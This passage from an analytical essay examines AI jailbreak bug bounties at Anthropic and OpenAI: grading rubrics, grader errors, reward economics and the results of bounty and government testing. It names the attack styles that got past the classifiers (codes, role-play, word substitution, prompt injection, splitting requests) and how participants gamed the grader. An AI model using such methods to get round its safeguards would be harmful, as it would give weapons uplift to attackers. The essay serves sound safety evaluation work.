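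Seven answers pass at half detail, so this is a high-risk vulnerability, but it is not a universal jailbreak because the answer to question 7 fails. If the pass mark were 10, as a rough stand-in for "similar detail", no answer would pass.

Changing the pass mark by one point would change the verdict. Three of the answers scored exactly 6, so if the mark were 7, only four would pass and the attack would no longer count as high-risk. If the mark were 5, all eight would pass and the attack would be universal. A grader that miscounted one topic per answer could have the same effect. The verdict also depends on how the definition is worded. Some people would call seven out of eight (87.5%) "the vast majority", and it would meet FAR.AI's 75% rule.

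A prompt fails OpenAI's test if it triggers moderation or misses a single question. The GPT-5 bounty had ten questions and the GPT-5.5 bounty had five. OpenAI (2025) also recognised a lesser success in its 2025 bounties, in which a team got all ten answers using several prompts. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI mentions a "predefined biosafety challenge" but does not give the number of questions.

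OpenAI's single-prompt requirement is stricter than the rules of Anthropic's 2024 bounty, which let participants build up to a question over several messages and reword each question separately. But OpenAI's published rules don't define a successful answer, so an outsider can't tell whether ten vague overviews would win the bounty. A vague overview would earn few points under Anthropic's rubric.

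### Why graders count details

Some attacks make the model's answers worse. According to Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that many attacks with high reported success rates got the model to comply but produced little real content. A company that paid for every answer that wasn't a refusal would pay for many of these nearly empty answers.

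This damage is hard to measure directly, because few people can tell whether a set of weapons instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. All eight of their attacks got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

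Cunningham and colleagues found large losses of accuracy in a more capable model, Claude Opus 4. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and let it reason before answering. It normally got 74.2% right, but this fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left the model only slightly better than that, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that do less damage to the model's performance.

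In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and professional red teamers who had been attacking real safeguards. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. An automated attack that Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest against deployed classifiers lowered Opus's score by only 2%. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

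The losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost about 40%. An attacker who wants help with a long project may therefore see a larger loss than 7.7%. The study also covered only Anthropic's models, used multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous ones, and included many jailbreaks that current classifiers would stop.

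Even so, Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers should not rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse seems sound. As models improve, an attack that gets past the classifiers will probably also get most of the detail, so the exact pass mark used in grading will matter less than it did in 2024.

### Can an answer fool the grader?

An answer with a serious mistake can still pass. The grader adds points for details in the rubric and takes none away for mistakes, so an answer with seven correct details and one error that would ruin the whole procedure still scores 7. The rubric can also be wrong, because a mistake that the unguarded model makes in most of its five answers becomes a rubric topic and earns a point. A high score shows that a jailbroken answer resembles an unguarded one, which is a fair test of the safeguards, but it doesn't show that either answer would work.

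StrongREJECT's grader would not solve this, because it scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues, who found that models had made up much of the content in their jailbroken answers, and that the made-up answers posed no real threat.

The 2024 grader was also flawed because it was instructed to give a point for any expected detail that appeared, even if the answer as a whole made no sense. For its automated tests, but not for the bounty, Anthropic added a final check in which a language model decided whether the answer addressed the question. Sharma and colleagues found that separating this check from the counting of details reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

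The highest-scoring reports mostly relied on harmless-sounding versions of the questions, or on very long answers that earned points through volume. The researchers read such answers themselves and found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them. They concluded that participants had attacked the weakest part of the system, the grading.

If so, the scores from that bounty overstate the danger. This is plausible, and Sharma and colleagues published supporting examples, but it is also a convenient conclusion for a company testing its own product. Outside specialists could check it by reading a sample of answers without knowing the grader's scores.

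Graders also miss harmful answers. Gao compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the answers people had called harmful, though about one in six of its alarms was false. Three general-purpose language models raised fewer false alarms but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers. When Gao added harmless text around harmful answers that these models had judged correctly, at least one version of the added text reversed between 57% and 100% of their verdicts.

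These were small, freely available models that gave a one-word verdict, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Anthropic's grader works through a list of details, so it may do much better. Participants in a bounty also have no reason to make a successful answer look harmless. But the range from 6% to 65% shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar check on a different grader. One person labelled 618 answers, most of them hard cases chosen because the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none. The person judged 494 to be successful attacks, and the grader judged 402. The grader caught 69% of those 494. Where its repeated verdicts on an answer disagreed, it matched the person no better than chance. Using the human labels raised the measured success rate by at most six percentage points for any safeguard,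 so the grader had made the safeguards look slightly better than they were.

Wrongly failed answers matter most when every answer has to pass. Suppose a grader recognises 95% of the answers that deserve to pass, and its mistakes are independent. A jailbreak that truly succeeds on all eight questions would then have only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting full marks, but a 99% chance of passing on at least six and counting as a high-risk vulnerability. An attack may therefore have succeeded on all eight questions even if none was graded as doing so.

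Feedback helps correct such mistakes. Anthropic promised participants detailed instructions and feedback when it announced the 2024 bounty. For most of the programme, it told them which answers had passed, but not their scores, and let them resubmit once.

### Do five or ten questions represent a whole subject?

A short list of questions can make a jailbreak look more universal than it is. If a method works on 80% of the dangerous questions in a subject, and the target questions are a random sample, the method has an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten. The chance is 17% with eight questions and 33% with five. By this measure, OpenAI made its test easier when it went from ten questions to five, unless the five are harder.

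Companies don't pick the questions at random, and the questions vary widely in difficulty. In the 2024 bounty, only four reports had an answer to the hardest question that passed at half detail, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak may therefore depend on one or two hard questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. This makes sense because a jailbreak that fails on an obscure question is still dangerous if it works on everything an attacker needs. But the result then depends on the company's idea of how an attack would unfold.

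Participants also know the questions while they develop their attacks, so they can adapt the wording to each one. Someone who spends weeks finding phrasing that works for eight questions may not have a method that works on a ninth. The bounty can still reward the result as a universal jailbreak, even though it is closer to eight narrow ones.

For its later tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues say that these examples improved the reports because participants could see what kind of answer the company wanted. The examples could also have taught participants how to collect points. A better check on universality would be to keep a few questions secret and try each successful method on them. The company would have to do this itself, and if a method took skill to apply, it might fail only because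 the staff were less skilled than its inventor.

### The sponsor as judge

Anthropic now awards bounties on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and reserves the final decision. Some discretion is necessary because the 2024 bounty showed that people will exploit a mechanical rule, and a company that had to pay for every high score would end up buying long, useless answers. The word "accurate" in the current terms suggests that Anthropic now tries to catch answers that are confident but wrong, although it does not explain how.

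The same company chooses the questions, writes the rubric, runs the grader, decides who gets paid and reports how well its safeguards did. This creates a conflict of interest, because each rejection saves the company money and improves its record. But it also has a strong reason to be fair, since if it rejects a real jailbreak, it remains exposed to it and may lose the researcher who found it.

Anthropic's publications suggest that it judged submissions generously in 2024. It accepted answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's, let people try again, and based payments on scores that it later considered too high for many answers. OpenAI has published even less about how it grades.

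Both companies could earn more trust without revealing their questions. Gao recommends that anyone who reports attack success rates also report how often the automated judge agrees with people on a sample of the same answers. A bounty could do the same and have specialists from outside the company read the sample. Those specialists could also rule on disputed reports, particularly near misses, where a single point may decide whether an attack counts as universal.

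## What a universal jailbreak is worth

A universal jailbreak can earn its finder $50,000 from OpenAI or up to $35,000 from Anthropic. Anthropic started with a maximum of $15,000 in August 2024, raised it to $25,000 in May 2025, and had reached $35,000 by March 2026. OpenAI doubled its $25,000 reward in July 2026.

| Date | Programme | Maximum reward | What earns it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | $15,000 | A novel universal jailbreak |
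| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demo | $20,000 | The first universal jailbreak to pass all eight levels |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak that clears all ten questions |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 | The first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions |
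| March 2026 | Anthropic, standing programme | $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July | A universal jailbreak that clears all five questions |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, standing programme | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, cyber programme | None announced | Not stated |

It is unclear whether Anthropic pays for cyber jailbreaks, because its announcement doesn't mention money. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, calls the programme a bug bounty but gives no amount. Anthropic may tell participants privately what it pays, but a researcher can't work out from the announcement whether several weeks spent on Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards would earn anything.

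### What the payment rules reward

Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, with more for answers that are more detailed and accurate. This gives participants a reason to keep pressing after they get half the detail, which was enough in 2024. The maximum is $35,000, but a payment could be much less. Anthropic doesn't publish the scale, so researchers deciding whether to apply have to guess what they might earn.

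In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak for GPT-5. Paying only the first finder limits the company's costs and encourages people to report quickly, but it also makes the prize worth less to each entrant. Suppose 20 equally skilled researchers each independently have a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak. If the company pays everyone who finds one, each researcher's chance is worth $1,250 on average. If it pays only the first, there is a 64% chance that someone wins, and each researcher is equally likely to be the winner. Each then has a 3.2% chance of winning, worth about $800.

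The bigger problem with rewarding only the first finder is that nobody is promised a reward for a second universal jailbreak that works differently, even though it is just as dangerous. Anthropic avoids this by paying for each novel jailbreak, although it then has to decide whether two methods are really different. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement no longer limits the prize to the first finder, but it doesn't explain what happens when two people report the same method.

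For GPT-5, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with more than one prompt. The premium for universality was the extra $15,000 it offered for doing so with a single prompt. This split seems sensible, since a set of prompts that covers the whole list would still help an attacker.

But a smaller prize can also delay reports. The announcement didn't say whether one team could win both prizes. If it couldn't, a team that had cleared the questions with several prompts might have kept working on a single prompt instead of reporting. Waiting would have raised its expected winnings if it thought it had more than a 40% chance of succeeding, since 40% of $25,000 is $10,000, ignoring the extra work and the risk of losing to a rival. OpenAI could have removed this incentive by promising to pay the difference if a team later improved its method.

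OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial wins at its discretion, but it doesn't state the amounts or conditions, so researchers can't plan around these awards. The awards partly address an objection Willison raised in February 2025. He was disappointed that Anthropic focused on a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown concerning gaps. He was right that partial jailbreaks are informative, and Anthropic did study the partial results from its 2024 bounty.

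Anthropic paid more in its February 2025 demo than it had advertised. It had offered a total of $30,000, with $20,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first to pass them with different jailbreaks. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a "borderline-universal" jailbreak and two used several jailbreaks. HackerOne doesn't give the individual payments. If the universal jailbreak earned $20,000 and the two teams with several jailbreaks earned $10,000 each, the borderline one earned $15,000.

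### What a researcher can expect to earn

A researcher's expected hourly pay is the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it, divided by the hours of work. The table below assumes that an attempt takes 100 hours and that a success earns the maximum reward, though the time needed varies widely between systems.

| Chance of success | $15,000 reward | $35,000 reward | $50,000 reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
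| 100% | $150 an hour | $350 an hour | $500 an hour |
| 20% | $30 | $70 | $100 |
| 5% | $7.50 | $17.50 | $25 |
| 1% | $1.50 | $3.50 | $5 |

Anthropic's bounty would be excellent pay at $350 an hour, but at $17.50 a skilled security researcher would earn much more from ordinary consulting. Someone who could otherwise earn $100 an hour would need at least a 29% chance of winning $35,000, or a 20% chance of winning $50,000, to break even on 100 hours of work.

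Earnings are also more uneven than averages suggest. A researcher who made ten separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would work 1,000 hours and still have a 60% chance of earning nothing. People with savings or a salary can take that risk more easily than freelancers.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher who is making no progress can stop after ten hours. Partial awards also raise expected pay. If the same researcher with a 5% chance of $35,000 also had a 20% chance of a $5,000 partial award, expected pay would rise from $17.50 to $27.50 an hour. Raising the top prize by $20,000 would increase expected pay by the same amount, but the researcher would be much more likely to go unpaid than with partial awards.

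Actual payments have been low for the work involved. The $55,000 from the February 2025 demo averages about $162 for each of the 339 participants, though nearly all of them earned nothing. The Decoder (2025) reported an estimate of 3,700 collective hours, which works out to about $15 an hour. That estimate dates from the day before the demo closed, so the true hourly average was slightly lower.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that 183 active participants in the 2024 bounty spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Even if one of them had won the full $15,000, the prize would have been less than $5 per hour of the group's work.

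So money can't be the only reason people take part. Some enjoy the challenge, want experience or hope to be noticed by an employer. Participants in the demo may have started before there was any prize. The demo opened on a Monday, and JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* quotes a post from that Wednesday in which Anthropic said it was "now offering" the two rewards.

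This is a good deal for the companies. At $150 an hour, 3,700 hours of professional testing would cost $555,000, about ten times what Anthropic paid. This comparison overstates the saving, because many participants were presumably amateurs and professionals working as a team would not have spent so many hours repeating one another's failures. But enthusiasm is a poor thing to rely on when testing safeguards against biological weapons, because the most useful testers may be scientists with well-paid jobs and little interest in jailbreaking for fun.

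### What an unclaimed reward shows

An unclaimed $35,000 bounty for a jailbreak suggests, but does not prove, that breaking the system costs more than $35,000. Economists of computer security have studied this idea for more than 20 years. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's security by its "market price of vulnerability", the amount a buyer has to offer before someone will supply a new flaw.

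Schechter's reasoning gives a range for the cost of an attack. A flaw that a researcher sells for $20,000 probably cost no more than that to find, while if nobody accepts an offer of $10,000, finding a flaw probably costs more than $10,000. A company can narrow the range by starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. After fixing the flaw, it can repeat the process, and if the price is higher the next time, the system has become harder to break.

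The argument also applies when success is uncertain. Suppose an attempt takes 100 hours, the researcher values an hour at $50, and the chance of success is 5%. Each attempt costs $5,000, and a jailbreak takes 20 attempts on average, for an expected cost of $100,000. A $35,000 reward is worth only $1,750 per attempt on average, so a researcher who cared only about money wouldn't try. A reward above $100,000 would make it worthwhile.

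Andy Ozment pointed out in *Bug Auctions* (2004) that Schechter's scheme amounts to an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts it, so designers can use auction theory. One lesson is that competition matters, because a researcher who has found a flaw gains by waiting for a higher price, and only the fear that somebody else will report it first stops them.

Rainer Böhme compared several kinds of vulnerability market in 2006, including "exploit derivatives", contracts that pay out if someone finds a flaw in a particular system by a set date. Their price would show how likely traders thought a break was, and people who believed the system was secure could profit by betting on it, whereas a bounty pays only those who break the system. But exploit derivatives would work poorly for biological jailbreaks, because traders would need to know whether anyone had succeeded, and the companies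 keep that confidential.

An unclaimed reward reveals the cost of a jailbreak only if enough capable people know about the offer, expect fair payment and have no better use for what they find. The jailbreak bounties only partly meet these conditions.

Few people can enter because nearly all the programmes admit only selected applicants. If 30 people in the world could break a system and the company has admitted two of them, an unclaimed reward mostly reflects what those two chose to do. Some of the others may have stayed away because of the confidentiality agreement, so a $35,000 reward has to compensate researchers for the publicity they give up as well as for their work.

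Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from knowing whether anyone has claimed a reward, because there may be no public record of payments. They need to see both the price and a sale to use Schechter's measure.

Researchers may also choose publicity over a bounty. Eduard Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek reported on a researcher who shared examples of what they said was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A public claim requires no application or list of questions, and it can bring attention even when the company disputes it. Researchers may prefer publicity because a bounty program would reject a weak finding, or because they want their name attached to a strong one.

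Rival buyers matter most for cyber jailbreaks. Software exploits already have a market, and in 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. A universal cyber jailbreak could help a criminal group find and use many exploits, so the group might pay well for one. A biological jailbreak would probably have fewer buyers, and a researcher would run enormous legal and moral risks by selling to them. It is therefore odd that the programme for cyber jailbreaks is the one with no advertised reward.

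How hard people tried to break a system is better evidence of its security than how much money the company offered. Participants in the 2024 bounty put in more than $150,000 of work, valued at $50 an hour, for a maximum reward of $15,000, and did not find a universal jailbreak. It is reasonable to conclude that the system was expensive for that group to break in two months, but not that breaking it would cost everyone $150,000, because one person with the right idea might need only a few days.

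Even if the price were reliable, its significance would depend on the attacker's budget. A $50,000 price might stop a lone novice, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group could easily spend more.

### How the rewards compare with those for ordinary security flaws

OpenAI can pay more for the most valuable security reports than its jailbreak bounty offers. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward for an exceptional security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 it raised rewards again, mainly for less exceptional flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security. The maximum for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000 before bonuses, or about $172,000 with them.

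The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* that OpenAI multiplies the basic reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and adds a loyalty bonus. The total of $171,925 for a flaw with a basic reward of $100,000 implies that the highest loyalty bonus is also 15%.

The same multipliers explain an example in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI said the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is almost exactly what $30,000 becomes with every bonus applied. A universal biological jailbreak therefore earns its finder about as much as a one-click account takeover reported by one of OpenAI's most loyal researchers.

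Maximum rewards are a poor guide to typical payments. In spring 2026 the technology news site DIGIT found that OpenAI's security bounty had recently paid an average of $590.95, less than 1% of its $100,000 maximum. The new Safety Bug Bounty had paid an average of $500 for two reports in its first few days. These averages include many small problems, whereas a universal jailbreak is by definition a serious one. But serious findings can also earn much less than the maximum. Punto Informatico reports that Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats, and considers OpenAI's earlier rewards low compared with those of its competitors.

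Mozilla's 0DIN programme advertised rewards from $500 to $15,000 when it launched in 2024. Its maximum matched Anthropic's at the time but is now well below what both developers offer for universal jailbreaks. 0DIN also buys much narrower jailbreaks, so a researcher has a better chance of earning something. For researchers who make a living from this work, frequent payments of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars may be more attractive than a small chance of $50,000.

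There are good reasons to price jailbreaks and security flaws differently. A security flaw can expose millions of people's data at once, and criminals will pay for it. A fix for a security flaw also tends to last longer than a fix for a jailbreak. But jailbreak researchers usually can't publish their work, which is a reason to pay them more.

### Would higher rewards help?

The strongest argument for higher rewards is that the present ones don't compensate skilled people for the high risk of failure. For someone with a 5% chance of success over 100 hours, the reward would have to be $200,000 to match a wage of $100 an hour. That sum is small compared with the harm a biological weapon could do, and a company would pay it only if someone found a universal jailbreak, which is when the information is most valuable.

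Raising rewards could, however, encourage researchers to hold back what they have found. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on 9 July 2026, less than three months after applications opened. Someone who had found a jailbreak in May and kept quiet until July could have earned an extra $25,000. Probably nobody outside OpenAI knew the increase was coming, but researchers who see rewards double repeatedly may start to expect it.

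Suppose a researcher holding a $25,000 jailbreak expects the reward to double in three months. Each month there is a 10% chance that a rival reports the same method or that an update stops it working. The jailbreak has a 73% chance of still qualifying for the reward after three months, so waiting is worth about $36,000 on average. Waiting would still be profitable if the reward took six months to double. If the monthly risk were 30%, the three-month chance would fall to 34%, and the researcher would earn more on average by reporting the jailbreak immediately.

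Hoarding is therefore more tempting when few people are looking, which is a disadvantage of small, invite-only programmes. It may become less tempting as AI systems do more of the searching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic said in November 2026 that people could no longer assume a software flaw was unlikely to be rediscovered independently, because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Automated searches could also make jailbreaks more likely to be rediscovered.

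When OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards in November, it applied the new amounts to reports it had not yet paid for and promised to top up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. The July announcement about jailbreaks contains no such promise. With a longer period of guaranteed top-ups, researchers would lose less by reporting early, and the company could still raise its rewards when it wanted to.

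Higher rewards could also bring more duplicate reports, since more people would be looking for the same weaknesses. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw. Applying that rule to jailbreaks would save money but lose some of the information that duplicates provide. If three people independently find the same method, an attacker could probably find it too, and the company should treat the repair as more urgent. A small payment for independent duplicates would encourage people to report them, though the company would need to guard against friends separately submitting a shared discovery.

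Poor reports are a more serious practical problem. Clubic notes that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable reports, some written by AI. Fixed questions and automatic grading partly protect the jailbreak programmes, because a report has to include answers that pass. But a larger reward would give people more reason to pad their answers for points, as some did in 2024.

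The companies should probably pay more, but raising the maximum is not the best first use of the extra money. Published payments for partial successes would attract people who can't afford to work for nothing, and bring in reports of weaknesses before somebody turned them into a universal jailbreak. For biology specialists, who are scarce and expensive, a company could pay for a fixed number of hours and add a bonus for success. The specialists would then have less reason to hoard a finding, and the company would get a record of what they had tried even if every attempt failed.

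## What the bounties and other testers have found

*State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had broken the safeguards of every leading system it had attacked. Some participants in Anthropic's bounties have found universal jailbreaks, but more than 1,700 hours of attacks on one recent system produced none. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the testers had different skills, attacked different subjects and had different access to the safeguards' inner workings.

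### Anthropic's 2024 bounty

About 800 people applied to Anthropic's 2024 bounty, and the company invited 405 of them. It considered their experience, available time and ethical judgment, and chose some motivated newcomers as well as professors and professional red teamers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

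These participants spent two months attacking a prototype set of classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and submitted 113 reports. Counting only answers with at least half the unguarded model's detail, nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none had answers to all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five.

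The figure of 3,000 hours that Anthropic usually quotes for this bounty is cautious. Sharma's team divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusted the total using a survey of participants' self-reported hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

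Anthropic paid out $95,000, more than the advertised maximum of $15,000, because that limit applied to each report. Nearly $3,000 went to people who answered the survey. The rest must have gone to partial successes, since nobody found a universal jailbreak. By the central estimate, participants earned a little under $20 an hour on average, which is poor pay for an expert.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and no company could sell a product that did that. Refusing so many requests also makes a system much harder to jailbreak, so the result shows that classifiers can stop a determined crowd, but not that they can do so while answering enough ordinary requests to be acceptable to customers.

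One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how the company had deployed the classifiers. The system is supposed to cut off an answer as soon as the output classifier flags it, but the mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier had recognised the harmful text, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers. But another component's failure would still have given an attacker the extra text, so the system as a whole arguably had a universal jailbreak while the mistake lasted.

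Cunningham and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's later tests, found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, as they had in the prototype. They concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. A company that tested its classifiers only in the laboratory would miss such bugs.

### The February 2025 demo

No one cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's public demo in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task, or about 900 chats and 11 hours each. According to Sharma and colleagues, all 339 cleared the first level, but only six cleared the seventh.

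Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, found the one universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp found a method that Anthropic considered borderline. He had to change it substantially for some of the questions and supply parts of the answer himself to pass the last one. Anthropic was right to treat this differently, because the safeguards are meant to stop novices, who wouldn't already know part of the answer. According to HackerOne, Andres Aldana and Valen Tagliabue, the first person to clear all the levels, each used several separate jailbreaks.

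The most successful attacks used codes, role-play, harmless words in place of suspicious ones, and prompt injection. Participants in 2024 had already used much the same kinds of attack, along with some that built up to a forbidden request gradually or broke it into innocent-looking pieces.

The demo's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short. The errors do not seem to have changed who won.

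One reason a crowd broke this system after 3,700 hours, when another had failed after a similar or larger effort, is that it got faster feedback. Participants in the demo could have an answer graded at once, while for most of the 2024 bounty they could submit a report and then retry once. Real attackers would have neither form of feedback. They would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether it was good, which is slow and difficult.

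Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week so that participants could learn their weaknesses. In a live product, the company could have investigated users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updated the safeguards in response. The demo's questions covered only chemical weapons, not biological, radiological or nuclear ones.

The classifiers had probably also become less strict by the time of the demo. Anthropic had by then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. If the demo used that version, which seems likely, participants faced a system that refused far fewer harmless questions and was therefore easier to jailbreak.

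### Later bounties on Anthropic's models

Cunningham and colleagues reported on four more systems, which participants attacked under largely the same rules. They do not give the total paid.

The oldest of the four designs guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. One classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked what the model wrote. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which got all eight questions answered at half detail. Participants reported that these four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find.

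This design refused only about 0.07% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. Its record was much worse than the prototype's, but is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary product could withstand in 2025.

Its successor, which checks the model's answer together with the question, guarded Claude Opus 4. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities, including a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to develop. That is nearly four times the earlier average, but it is a single case, and participants sent only about a third as many queries to this system as to the older one. A few more weeks of testing might have produced a quicker method.

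The 27 and 100 hours also cover only the people who succeeded. Someone who gave up after 60 hours isn't included in the average, so a new attacker can't count on succeeding after 27 hours and might never succeed.

Anthropic next tested a design that needs less compute, also on Opus 4, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities, after an average of 33 hours. Cunningham and colleagues write that no single jailbreak answered all eight questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's. But they had required only half that detail when judging the two earlier designs, and they do not say whether any of the five attacks would have met that easier standard on all eight questions, so the counts for the three designs (four, one and none) are not directly comparable.

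According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper thanks AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but does not name the experts who broke this one or say how long they took. The footnote is important because it shows that the bounty missed jailbreaks other people could find, even though its participants sent 569,000 queries.

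The fourth design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combined a larger classifier with a check on the model's internal activity. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. They did not find a universal jailbreak, even at half detail. Anthropic reported that participants in a bounty before the launch of Claude Fable 5 also found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

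| System tested | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | About 4,720 hours, 183 active participants | No universal jailbreak, apart from one caused by a deployment mistake |
| Public demo, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours, 339 participants | One universal, one borderline |
| Separate question and answer checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | Four universal at half detail |
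| Combined check, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | One universal at half detail |
| Two-stage check, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | None at similar detail, but outside experts found some |
| Production system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | None at half detail |
| Claude Fable 5, before launch | More than 1,000 hours | None |

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes other testing done before the model's release in July 2026, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks, attacks by four private red-teaming organisations and several rounds of testing by AISI. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

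The automated search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. To test how useful a jailbreak was, OpenAI applied it to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which a model may have to use its tools hundreds of times.

The best jailbreak from the search barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found on Claude.

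With blocking on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. Long tasks give safeguards many chances to intervene, which probably explains much of the drop. But 10% is high for cyberattacks, because a criminal who tries ten targets may need only one success. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and brought the rate for this attack down to zero, which shows only that it had fixed an attack it already knew about.

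The four private organisations began testing on 3 June, about five weeks before the system card appeared, and concentrated on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them special access to the model that showed its safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but does not say how many jailbreaks there were or how many hours they took.

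### Government testers

AISI had similar access and broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round up to launch. OpenAI says many of the universal jailbreaks took only hours to develop. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

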